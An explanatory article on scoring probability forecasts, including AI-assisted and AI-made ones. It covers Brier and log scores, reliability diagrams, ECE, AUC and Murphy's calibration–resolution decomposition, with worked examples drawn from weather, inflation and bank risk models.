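# Calibration and discrimination in the evaluation of AI-assisted forecasting and judgment

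## What do calibration and discrimination mean in a forecast?

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 1, that a defined event will happen, such as a 0.7 (or 70%) chance of rain tomorrow. Weather services, doctors, intelligence analysts, gamblers and AI systems all make them. Such forecasts can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the event happens, and they discriminate when their probabilities differ between occasions when the event happens and occasions when it does not. A forecaster can have either one without the other, so evaluating whether AI improves forecasts requires asking which of the two it improves. Most of the tools for measuring this come from meteorology.

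A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days when they forecast 20%, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts. A single dry day after a 70% forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, because the forecast allowed a 30% chance of no rain.

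Discrimination is the ability to give different forecasts to events that happen and events that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe it as consistently giving "larger (or different)" probabilities to the outcomes that occur. The probabilities don't have to be larger, so someone who gives a 20% chance of rain before every wet day and 80% before every dry one discriminates perfectly, even though the probabilities are reversed.

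Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. The base rate, the share of questions on which the event happened, is then 30%. A base-rate forecaster, who says 30% every morning, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A 40/60 forecaster says 40% before every dry day and 60% before every wet one. This forecaster discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it never rains after a forecast of 40% and always rains after one of 60%.

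Anyone who has kept a record of past forecasts and outcomes will prefer the 40/60 forecaster, because they can read 40% as "dry" and 60% as "wet" and have a perfect forecast. This is an extreme case of recalibration, which means replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. Recalibration cannot do the same for the base-rate forecaster. Zhu and Ebert, of the American and Australian weather services, write that statistical correction can in principle always enforce calibration, but cannot improve how well the forecasts separate one situation from another. Recalibration requires a record, though. A listener without one, who cancels a picnic only when the chance of rain is 70% or more, will never cancel because of the 40/60 forecaster's forecasts and will get wet on all 30 rainy days.

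### The Brier score and the log score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way of marking forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to play the system by announcing something other than what they thought. The score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. In its usual modern form, with $x_i$ for the forecast and $y_i$ for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is

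$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, always being certain of the wrong outcome scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the scores in his 1950 paper are twice what they would be today. The paper's worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while saying 30% each time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, those scores are about 0.10 and 0.21.

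The log score (also called the logarithmic score) looks at the probability the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened, and takes its negative logarithm:

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,y_i \ln x_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-x_i)\,\bigr]$$

Lower scores are again better. A forecaster who gave 60% to what happened scores 0.51, one who gave it 1% scores 4.6, and one who gave it 0% gets an infinite score, which no other forecasts can offset.

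People disagree about whether the log score should penalize a forecaster infinitely for ruling out something that then happens. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared several institutions' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinitely bad log score, because at least once it had ruled out what then happened. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, is more sympathetic to the penalty, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet.

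MacKay also criticizes the Brier score for depending on how a forecaster divides probability among the outcomes that did not happen. For example, one forecaster gives Brazil probabilities of 55%, 45% and 0% for a win, draw and loss against Ghana, and another gives 50%, 30% and 20%. If Brazil win, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score despite having given a win the lower probability. This problem does not arise when there are only two possible outcomes. The Brier score remains popular partly because it is easy to work with, and in particular because it splits into one part for calibration, one for discrimination and one determined by the base rate.

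Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that their expected value is best when forecasters state what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a paper of 1968 and the idea to 1952 at the latest. A short calculation shows how it works. A forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and wonders what number $x$ to announce. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected Brier score is

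$$0.7(1-x)^2 + 0.3x^2 = 0.21 + (x-0.7)^2$$

The 0.21 is the same whatever the forecaster says. The other term is zero only at $x = 0.7$, so the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest forecast of 70%, 0.25 for a forecast of 90% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Under Brier's score, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Using the plain distance between forecast and outcome as the penalty looks just as reasonable, but the expected penalty then becomes $0.7 - 0.4x$. That is 0.42 for the honest forecast and only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

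The incentive to report honest probabilities holds only if the reward is proportional to the score. In a tournament with a single prize, forecasters who are trailing near the end have a better chance of winning if they make bold predictions they don't believe. When MacKay was leading a World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games to go, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead.

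### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", so the standard plot of it is called a reliability diagram. The diagram groups forecasts into bins by stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and has one point per bin, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the stated probabilities were too high, and a point above it means that they were too low. In the example in the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, an event forecast at 65% happened about 55% of the time, so its point falls a little below the diagonal. The base-rate forecaster has a single point, exactly on the diagonal at 30%. The 40/60 forecaster has two points, one at an observed frequency of 0% and the other at 100%.

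Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the forecasts.

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\,o_k - e_k\,\bigr|$$

For bin $k$, $n_k$ is the number of forecasts, $o_k$ is the observed frequency of the event, and $e_k$ is the average forecast. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) gives the formula with ten bins, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applies it to neural networks. In neural network research, the "event" is usually that the model's answer is right, and the "forecast" is the model's confidence in that answer.

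ECE does not measure discrimination. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that gets half its answers right. If the model gives every answer a confidence of 50%, its ECE is a perfect 0. If it gives every right answer 75% and every wrong answer 25%, it separates them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, likewise warn that a model can lower its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

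The choice of bins can change the ECE even when the forecasts stay the same. With narrow bins, the 40/60 forecaster has an ECE of 0.40. If both kinds of forecast go into one wide bin, the average forecast is 46% and the observed frequency is 30%, so the ECE is 0.16. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a review that says the freedom to choose bins lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident.

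### ROC curves and AUC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows discrimination. Every forecast above a chosen threshold counts as a warning of rain. The hit rate is the share of wet days that had a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of dry days that had one. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, uses an invented year with 105 wet days and 260 dry ones. Warnings preceded 82 of the wet days and 38 of the dry ones, so the hit rate was 0.78 and the false alarm rate was 0.15.

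Each warning threshold gives one point on the ROC curve, which plots false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical axis. Lowering the threshold brings more hits and usually more false alarms, so the curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the forecaster never warns, to the top right, where the forecaster warns every day. The closer the curve bends towards the top left, the better the discrimination. For the 40/60 forecaster, a threshold of 50% catches every wet day without a false alarm, so the curve passes through the top left corner. The base-rate forecaster can only warn every day or never, and the line between those two points is the diagonal that guessing would produce.

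AUC, the area under this curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure calibration. Halving every forecast leaves it unchanged. A forecaster who says 1% before every dry day and 2% before every wet day has an AUC of 1, but someone who takes those forecasts at face value will never expect rain.

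For the hundred days with 30 wet ones, the four measures come out as follows.

| | Always says 30% | Says 40% before dry days, 60% before wet ones |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.51 |

ECE and AUC rank the two forecasters in opposite orders. The Brier and log scores, which respond to both qualities, favor the forecaster with better discrimination here, but that depends on the numbers. If the second forecaster had said 49% and 51%, the AUC would still be 1, but the Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

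### Sharpness

Discrimination is easy to confuse with sharpness, which is how far the forecasts lie from the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery point out that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, so it can be measured before the outcomes are known. Discrimination also depends on the outcomes. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100% is as sharp as possible but does not discriminate at all. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to all the others discriminates perfectly, even though the two forecasts barely differ.

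For a calibrated forecaster, sharpness and discrimination go together. If it rains on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast and on 90% of the days with a 90% forecast, the extreme probabilities are evidence that the forecaster can tell the days apart. This is the reason for the advice, which Gneiting and Raftery repeat, to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Forecasts sharper than that are over-extreme, meaning that their probabilities are closer to 0 and 1 than the forecaster's ability to tell cases apart justifies.

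### What "AI assistance" covers

None of these measures depends on who or what produced the forecast, but when AI is involved, evaluators need to be clear about whose forecast they are scoring. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), for example, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model as they worked. In such cases, the forecast to score is the person's final answer, which combines their own knowledge with whatever they took from the model.

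A person may also have learned from a model, in which case the evaluation concerns how well they judge afterwards, perhaps without a model. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) studies this kind of learning in novices, who looked at images of white blood cells and stated how certain they were that each one was a "blast", an immature cell.

Finally, when a model forecasts alone, the probabilities to score are its own. Developers seldom publish figures that would help evaluate them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave any on calibration.

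## How is one score split into calibration and discrimination?

Because the Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, a change in the total doesn't reveal which of them changed. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the score into a part for each quality, plus a part for the difficulty of the questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

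To calculate the parts, put all the questions that received the same probability into one group. (If the forecasts take many different values, analysts have to sort them into bins first, which brings problems of its own.) Group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ questions. The forecaster gave each of them the probability $e_k$, and the event happened on a share $o_k$ of them. With $\bar{y}$ for the base rate over all the questions, the three parts are

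$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(e_k - o_k)^2$$

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{y})^2$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Calibration error averages the same gaps as ECE, but squares them first, so large gaps count for more. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because lower values are better. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) points out that the square root of calibration error is easier to read because it is on the same scale as the forecasts. For example, a calibration error of 0.04 corresponds to a typical gap of 20 percentage points.

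Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups lie from the base rate. The stated probabilities $e_k$ don't appear in its formula and only determine which questions share a group, so a forecaster who changed every 20% forecast to 80% and every 80% forecast to 20% would keep the same resolution. The glossary of CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that a forecasting system can have resolution even if its forecasts are wrong.

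The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate and, as Zhu and Ebert stress, not on the quality of the forecasts. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen, and falls to 0.09 at a base rate of 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. It still affects comparisons between sets of questions. A Brier score of 0.09 is excellent if half the events happened, but if only a tenth did, anyone who knew the base rate could have achieved it by forecasting 10% every time.

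Despite its name, the "uncertainty" term can include variation that a better-informed forecaster could predict. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of an event that has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. The base rate is 50%, so the uncertainty term is 0.25, which is also the score of someone who always says 50%. A forecaster who can recognize the two kinds of case, and forecasts 90% or 10% accordingly, scores 0.09. So 0.16 of the 0.25 was due to a lack of information, and that amount counts as resolution for the forecaster who has the information.

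Murphy's formulas also account for the earlier scores on 100 days, 30 of them wet. The base-rate forecaster had no calibration error and no resolution, so their score was the uncertainty term, 0.21. The 40/60 forecaster had a calibration error of 0.16 and a resolution of 0.21, the maximum possible for those days, so their score was 0.16 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.16.

### A short derivation

Murphy's own derivation was long and partly geometrical. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter one, which starts by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same questions. These are the forecasts as issued, the recalibrated forecasts (each $e_k$ replaced by $o_k$), and a constant forecast of the base rate. Writing $B$ for the Brier score of each set,

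$$B_{\text{issued}} = [B_{\text{issued}} - B_{\text{recalibrated}}] - [B_{\text{base rate}} - B_{\text{recalibrated}}] + B_{\text{base rate}}$$

This equation holds for any three numbers, because everything on the right cancels except the score of the issued forecasts. We still need to show that the first bracket is the calibration error, the second is the resolution and the last term is the uncertainty.

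Take the questions in group $k$ and suppose that someone gives all of them the same forecast $c$. The event happened on a share $o_k$ of them, so the average penalty in the group is

$$o_k(1-c)^2 + (1-o_k)c^2 = (c-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

The same algebra shows why honest forecasts have the best expected Brier score. For the issued forecasts, $c$ is $e_k$, so the penalty is $(e_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. For the recalibrated forecasts, $c$ is $o_k$, so the penalty is just $o_k(1-o_k)$. For the constant forecast, $c$ is $\bar{y}$, so the penalty is $(\bar{y}-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. Subtracting cancels $o_k(1-o_k)$ in both brackets, and averaging over the groups gives Murphy's formulas for calibration error and resolution. The uncertainty term comes from treating all the questions as one group with the forecast $\bar{y}$.

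In this derivation, calibration error is the amount by which recalibrating the forecasts would have improved the score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a forecast that always gives the base rate.

The improvement from recalibration is hypothetical, because the recalibrated forecasts use the outcomes of the same questions on which they are scored. Correcting new forecasts requires a record of old ones. In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) doubts that many forecasters keep such a record and adds that the world may change between the old forecasts and the new ones. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado learned a correction from one part of a German credit dataset and tested it on another. Recalibration improved the log score of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but worsened that of a random forest (a model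 that averages many decision trees) from 0.52 to 0.63.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a person estimates the probability of "yes" for 200 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to half of them turns out to be yes. Working alone, the person says 35% on 100 questions, 35 of which turn out to be yes, and 65% on the other 100, 65 of which turn out to be yes. With an AI assistant, the person says 5% on 100 questions, 25 of which turn out to be yes, and 95% on the other 100, 75 of which turn out to be yes.

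The unaided person's 35% forecasts receive a penalty of $0.65^2$ on 35 questions and $0.35^2$ on 65 questions, which totals 22.75, or 0.2275 per question. By symmetry, the 65% forecasts receive the same penalty. The aided person's 5% forecasts receive $0.95^2$ on 25 questions and $0.05^2$ on 75 questions, which also totals 22.75, so the two Brier scores are identical.

| | Unaided | Aided | Aided, after recalibration |
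|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 35% and 65% | 5% and 95% | 25% and 75% |
| Observed frequencies | 35% and 65% | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.1875 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

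The AUC of the aided forecasts is the probability that a randomly chosen event that came true had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting half. The first event had a forecast of 95% with probability 0.75, and the second had a forecast of 5% with probability 0.75, so the forecasts were in the right order in 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of pairs. They were equal in another 0.375 of pairs, so the AUC is 0.5625 + 0.375/2 = 0.75.

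With the assistant, the person became much better at telling the questions apart but also became over-extreme, and the second effect exactly cancelled the first. An evaluator who looked only at the Brier score would therefore conclude that the assistant had made no difference. A reader who knew about both effects could treat every 5% as 25% and every 95% as 75%, and the adjusted forecasts would score 0.1875. If an assistant had instead improved calibration but reduced resolution, relabelling the forecasts would not recover the lost information.

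Calibration and discrimination can improve by different amounts. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) examined thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology edit automated forecasts by hand. The automated forecasts scored worse than the best constant forecast. The edited forecasts scored about the same as the constant forecast, and the improvement came mainly from better calibration. The meteorologists were mostly correcting the automated probabilities rather than adding information about where storms would strike. A new version of the automated guidance improved both calibration and discrimination and beat the constant forecast.

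Economic forecasts can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly. Pohle split the errors of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members predict inflation and growth. Their forecasts for the next quarter were far worse than those for the current quarter, but Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in either. The next-quarter forecasts had lower resolution, so recalibration wouldn't have helped.

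Loveday and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true chance of every event. The chances ranged from 0 to 50%, with an average of 12.5%, and a forecaster who stated them exactly had a Brier score of 0.100. Halving every forecast raised the score to 0.106 and doubling every forecast raised it to 0.125, but neither change affected resolution. Doubling was worse than forecasting the base rate for every event, which would have scored 0.109, the value of the uncertainty term. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points to the true chances gave a score of 0.108, close to the score for halving them. Noise is harder to correct than halving or doubling, because it blurs the differences between events as well as distorting the probabilities.

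### Other scores

Siegert's first equation only adds and subtracts scores, so it holds for any score. But it takes a proof to show that the bracketed terms still measure what they are named for, and in particular that neither can be negative. Bröcker proved this in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) for every strictly proper score, meaning one for which only the honest forecast is optimal. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had obtained a similar result for yes-or-no events in 1982.

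The general version uses two quantities. Let $H(o)$ be the penalty that a forecaster should expect for an event with a true chance $o$ if they state that chance. Let $D(x,o)$ be the extra penalty they should expect if they state $x$ instead. Then

$$\text{score} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} D(e_k,o_k) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} D(\bar{y},o_k) + H(\bar{y})$$

The terms are in the same order as in Murphy's formula. For the Brier score, $D(x,o) = (x-o)^2$ and $H(o) = o(1-o)$, which gives Murphy's three expressions. If a score is strictly proper, $D$ is positive whenever the stated probability differs from the true one. Calibration error is therefore zero only if the forecasts are calibrated, and resolution is zero only if every group has the same observed frequency.

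For the log score, the two quantities are well known in information theory:

$$H(o) = -o\ln o - (1-o)\ln(1-o)$$

$$D(x,o) = o\ln\frac{o}{x} + (1-o)\ln\frac{1-o}{1-x}$$

$H$ is the entropy, the average amount of information needed to settle the question. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the penalty for relying on the probability $x$ when the right one is $o$. Weijs, van Nooijen and van de Giesen (2010), in *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition*, call the resulting terms "information–theoretical twins" of Murphy's. Resolution becomes the mutual information of the forecast and the outcome, which is the average amount of information that the forecast gives about the outcome. Calibration error is the additional penalty for stating the wrong probabilities.

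In the example with 200 questions, the uncertainty term of the log score is 0.693. The unaided forecasts supply 0.046 of this as resolution, or about 7%, and the aided ones supply 0.131, or about 19%. But the aided forecasts also have a calibration error of 0.225. The log scores are therefore

$$\text{unaided: } 0 - 0.046 + 0.693 = 0.647$$

$$\text{aided: } 0.225 - 0.131 + 0.693 = 0.787$$

The aided and unaided forecasts tie on the Brier score, but on the log score the aided ones are clearly worse. They are even worse than saying 50% to every question, which would score 0.693. Loveday and colleagues explain the difference between the scores by considering people who use forecasts, each of whom acts once the probability passes some threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas the log score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 100%. Saying 5% when the right figure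 is 25% does the most harm to people with low thresholds. Whether the assistant seems to have done harm therefore depends on the score, but resolution nearly triples on both.

### When one forecaster is better informed than another

The aided person seems to know more than the unaided one, and Bröcker's paper gives a precise sense in which they do. One set of forecasts is *sufficient* for another if someone with only the first set could combine it with random draws to produce forecasts with the same statistical record as the second.

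The aided forecasts are sufficient for the unaided ones, meaning that someone could reproduce the unaided person's record by randomly relabeling the aided forecasts. They would first relabel 80 of the 100 questions marked 5% as 35%. On average, 20 of those 80 come true. They would also relabel 20 of the 100 questions marked 95% as 35%, and on average 15 of those come true. That makes 100 questions marked 35%, of which 35 come true on average, as in the unaided person's record. They would relabel the remaining 100 questions as 65%, and on average 65 of those come true. The unaided forecasts can't reproduce the aided record this way, because any mix of a group in which 35% of the events happen and a group in which 65% happen has a rate between 35% and 65%, while the aided person's groups have rates of 25% and 75%.

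Bröcker showed that if one set of forecasts is sufficient for another, its resolution is at least as high on every strictly proper score. The difference in resolution is the average divergence between the observed frequencies of the groups in which the two sets place each question. In 80% of cases, the imitator moves a question by 10 points, from a 25% group to a 35% group or from a 75% group to a 65% group. In the other 20%, the move is 40 points. The divergence on the Brier score is the squared difference, so the loss of resolution is $0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.04$, which is the difference between 0.0625 and 0.0225.

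The guarantee covers only resolution. Bröcker warns that if forecasts are miscalibrated, a score may rank either set higher, even when one is sufficient for the other. A better informed forecaster's loss on calibration can equal their gain in resolution, as in the tie on the Brier score, or exceed it, as on the log score.

Zhu and Ebert describe calibration and resolution as independent attributes, but a change that affects one can also affect the other. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which two calibrated forecasters each say either 25% or 75%. When both say 25% the event never happens, when both say 75% it always happens, and when they disagree it happens half the time. All four combinations are equally common. Each forecaster alone has a resolution of 0.0625 and a Brier score of 0.1875. Averaging their forecasts doubles the resolution to 0.125, because the average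 shows whether they agree. But the average is not calibrated, since the event never happens when the average is 25%. Calibration error rises from 0 to 0.031, though the Brier score still improves to 0.156. The same could happen if one forecaster were a person and the other an AI system. Moving the 25% and 75% averages closer to 0% and 100% would correct their excessive caution.

Sufficiency can't rank every pair of forecasters. Each may have information that the other lacks, so that neither can imitate the other. Bröcker thinks it plausible that their ranking then depends on which score the evaluator uses.

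### Resolution and AUC

Both resolution and AUC measure discrimination, and in the example both rose. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) notes that better resolution will generally raise AUC. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) suggested that AUC might measure resolution alone, since it depends only on the order of the forecasts, but noted that nobody had yet established a formal connection. Bröcker (2014), in *Resolution and discrimination*, showed that forecasts have no resolution exactly when they have no discrimination, which happens exactly when forecast and outcome are statistically independent.

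Forecasts that do carry information can still rank differently on the two measures. One reason is that AUC depends on the direction of the forecasts. A forecaster who says 20% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one has the highest possible resolution and an AUC of 0. (Loveday and colleagues use a version of the resolution term that allows only recalibration that keeps the forecasts in order, and it gives such a forecaster no credit.)

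They can also disagree when no forecaster has the direction wrong. Suppose two calibrated forecasters answer the 200 questions. The first says 30% on 100 of them and 70% on the other 100. The second says 100% on 20 events that will happen, 0% on 20 that won't, and 50% on the remaining 160.

| | Says 30% or 70% | Certain about 40 questions, 50% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.05 |
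| AUC | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.20 |

To see why, consider the difference between one forecaster's forecasts for two random questions. For calibrated forecasters, resolution is half the average *squared* difference, while AUC increases with the average *absolute* difference. Squaring gives more weight to a few large differences than to many moderate ones, so resolution favors the forecaster who is sure about a few questions, while AUC favors the one who knows a little about all of them.

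Base rates also affect AUC and resolution differently. The aided person gave 95% to three quarters of the events that came true and to one quarter of those that didn't. If those proportions stayed the same on questions with a base rate of 10%, the AUC would still be 0.75, but resolution would fall from 0.0625 to 0.0096, or from 25% to about 11% of the uncertainty term. AUC is thus easier to compare between sets of questions. But resolution is in the same units as the Brier score, so an evaluator can compare a gain in resolution directly with a loss in calibration.

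### The choice of reference forecast

Resolution measures how much better the recalibrated forecasts are than a constant forecast of the base rate. Siegert argues this is often a poor comparison, because anyone may be able to make a better forecast than the base rate. The reference should be the forecast people would use if they didn't have the one under evaluation.

Siegert's example uses forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe, made in April and May of each year from 1983 to 2009. The score is a relative of the Brier score for forecasts of a quantity. It is measured in kelvin, and lower is better. The recalibrated forecasts scored 0.136. A reference forecast based on the temperatures of all the years together scored 0.215, so resolution was 0.0787. But summers were getting warmer, so a "persistence" forecast, which predicts each summer from the one before, did better than the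 first reference, scoring 0.179. Against persistence, the same forecasts had a resolution of only 0.0429. Nearly half of the information they appeared to contain was already available from the previous summer's temperature. Their calibration error was 0.0016 in both comparisons.

For an AI assistant, the natural fallback is whatever the person would have said without it. Using the unaided forecasts as the reference in the example with 200 questions gives

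$$0.2275 = 0.04 - 0.04 + 0.2275$$

The first 0.04 is the aided person's calibration error. The second is what the assistance added apart from calibration, and the final term is the unaided score. This interpretation holds because the unaided person was calibrated. If they hadn't been, part of the second term would have come from correcting their calibration. To isolate the gain in information, an evaluator would then have to recalibrate both sets of forecasts before comparing them.

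## When does an average score hide a gain or a loss that matters?

In the example with 200 questions, better discrimination and worse calibration cancelled exactly, so the Brier score showed no effect of the assistant. Exact cancellation is rare, but the total can mislead without it. If two forecasters differ in only one component, random variation in the other can obscure the difference.

### Two surveys of inflation

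Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, found that average scores hid an important difference between two sets of forecasts of US inflation over the coming year. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the Michigan Survey of Consumers, which samples the public at random, over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020. The professionals had the lower average squared error, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.284). Earlier comparisons of the two surveys had also been inconclusive.

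Dimitriadis and Puke then split each score. Inflation is a number rather than a yes-or-no event, so they recalibrated the forecasts by fitting a straight line to the past record, replacing each forecast $x$ with $a + bx$. Writing $S$ for the average score of each set of forecasts,

$$\text{calibration error} = S_{\text{issued}} - S_{a+bx}$$

$$\text{discrimination} = S_{\text{constant}} - S_{a+bx}$$

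These are Siegert's two brackets, computed with a fitted line instead of groups or bins. The regression finds the $a$ and $b$ that give the best score on the data. The possible values include $a=0$ and $b=1$, which leaves the forecasts unchanged, and $b=0$, which gives a constant forecast. The recalibrated forecasts therefore score at least as well as either, so neither component can be negative. A straight line would miss some kinds of miscalibration, but their checks found no sign of that here.

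To test whether two forecasters are equally well calibrated, Dimitriadis and Puke divide the difference between the two calibration errors by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. This works if both forecasters are at least somewhat miscalibrated. If both are perfectly calibrated, the estimated errors don't follow a normal distribution, and they are still slightly above zero because the regression fits some of the noise. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore also test whether each calibration error is zero. They conclude that the forecasters differ only if the first test finds a difference and at least one of the errors is clearly above zero. The test for equal discrimination works the same way.

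This double requirement makes the tests conservative. In simulations of 500 forecasts like these, their false positive rate stayed at or below the intended 10%. But when the forecasters differed in only one component, the test for that component detected the difference more often than a test of the total scores.

In the inflation surveys, Dimitriadis and Puke found no significant difference in calibration between professionals and consumers, but the professionals' forecasts discriminated significantly better (p = 0.037). They could not rule out that the consumers' forecasts had no discrimination. The evidence is only moderate, since they made three comparisons (total, calibration and discrimination) and correcting strictly for this would require a p-value below 0.017. But the result is more plausible because there was good reason to expect professionals to know more about inflation.

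A trial of an AI assistant could produce the same pattern, so finding "no significant difference in Brier score" would not show that the assistant had left discrimination unchanged.

### When the best forecast fails a calibration test

In their other application, Dimitriadis and Puke tested several risk models that banks use on S&P 500 share index futures, over 3,617 trading days from 2008 to the end of 2021. A bank's 1% Value-at-Risk forecast for tomorrow is a level that the market's return should fall below on only 1% of days.

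The simplest model, historical simulation, uses as its forecast the level that returns fell below on 1% of the previous 250 trading days. Its forecasts change slowly. GARCH, a standard statistical model, responds to recent daily returns, and HAR also uses price movements within each day. The score in the table is a proper score for this kind of forecast, and its uncertainty term is 5.579 for all three models.

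| | Historical simulation | GARCH | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with returns below the forecast (should be 1%) | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| p-value of calibration test (low means miscalibrated) | 0.321 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.148 | 0.270 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.543 | 1.638 | 1.831 |
| Total score (lower is better) | 5.114 | 4.089 | 4.018 |

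HAR has the best score but fails the calibration test, which historical simulation passes despite having by far the worst score. Recalibrating both would widen the gap between their scores, leaving HAR at 3.75 and historical simulation at 5.04. In forecasts of the variance of returns, HAR again scored better than GARCH, but only GARCH passed the calibration test.

Banking rules rely on tests of this kind, called backtests. Dimitriadis and Puke see this as a potentially serious shortcoming, because the rules could reject the most informative model and accept one that is slow to respond to a crisis. They point out that calibration is much easier to achieve with forecasts that hardly vary than with forecasts that vary a lot.

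The regulators do have a point. Returns fell below HAR's forecasts more than twice as often as they should have, so a bank that relied on those forecasts would have been underprepared. Historical simulation didn't pass every backtest either, failing two that check for clusters of bad days.

A constant forecast of the base rate is the extreme case, with perfect calibration and no discrimination. One objection to reporting the components at all is that only the total is a proper score, so a forecaster paid for one component alone has no reason to report what they believe. If paid for calibration, they can always state the base rate. If paid for resolution, they can attach any numbers to the groups, since relabelling the groups doesn't change the resolution.

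The objection is right about rewards and rankings, which should depend on a proper total score. But a proper total score can't measure information alone. It seems fair to give all constant forecasts the same score, since none of them distinguishes one occasion from another. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no strictly proper score that averages a separate penalty for each forecast can do this.

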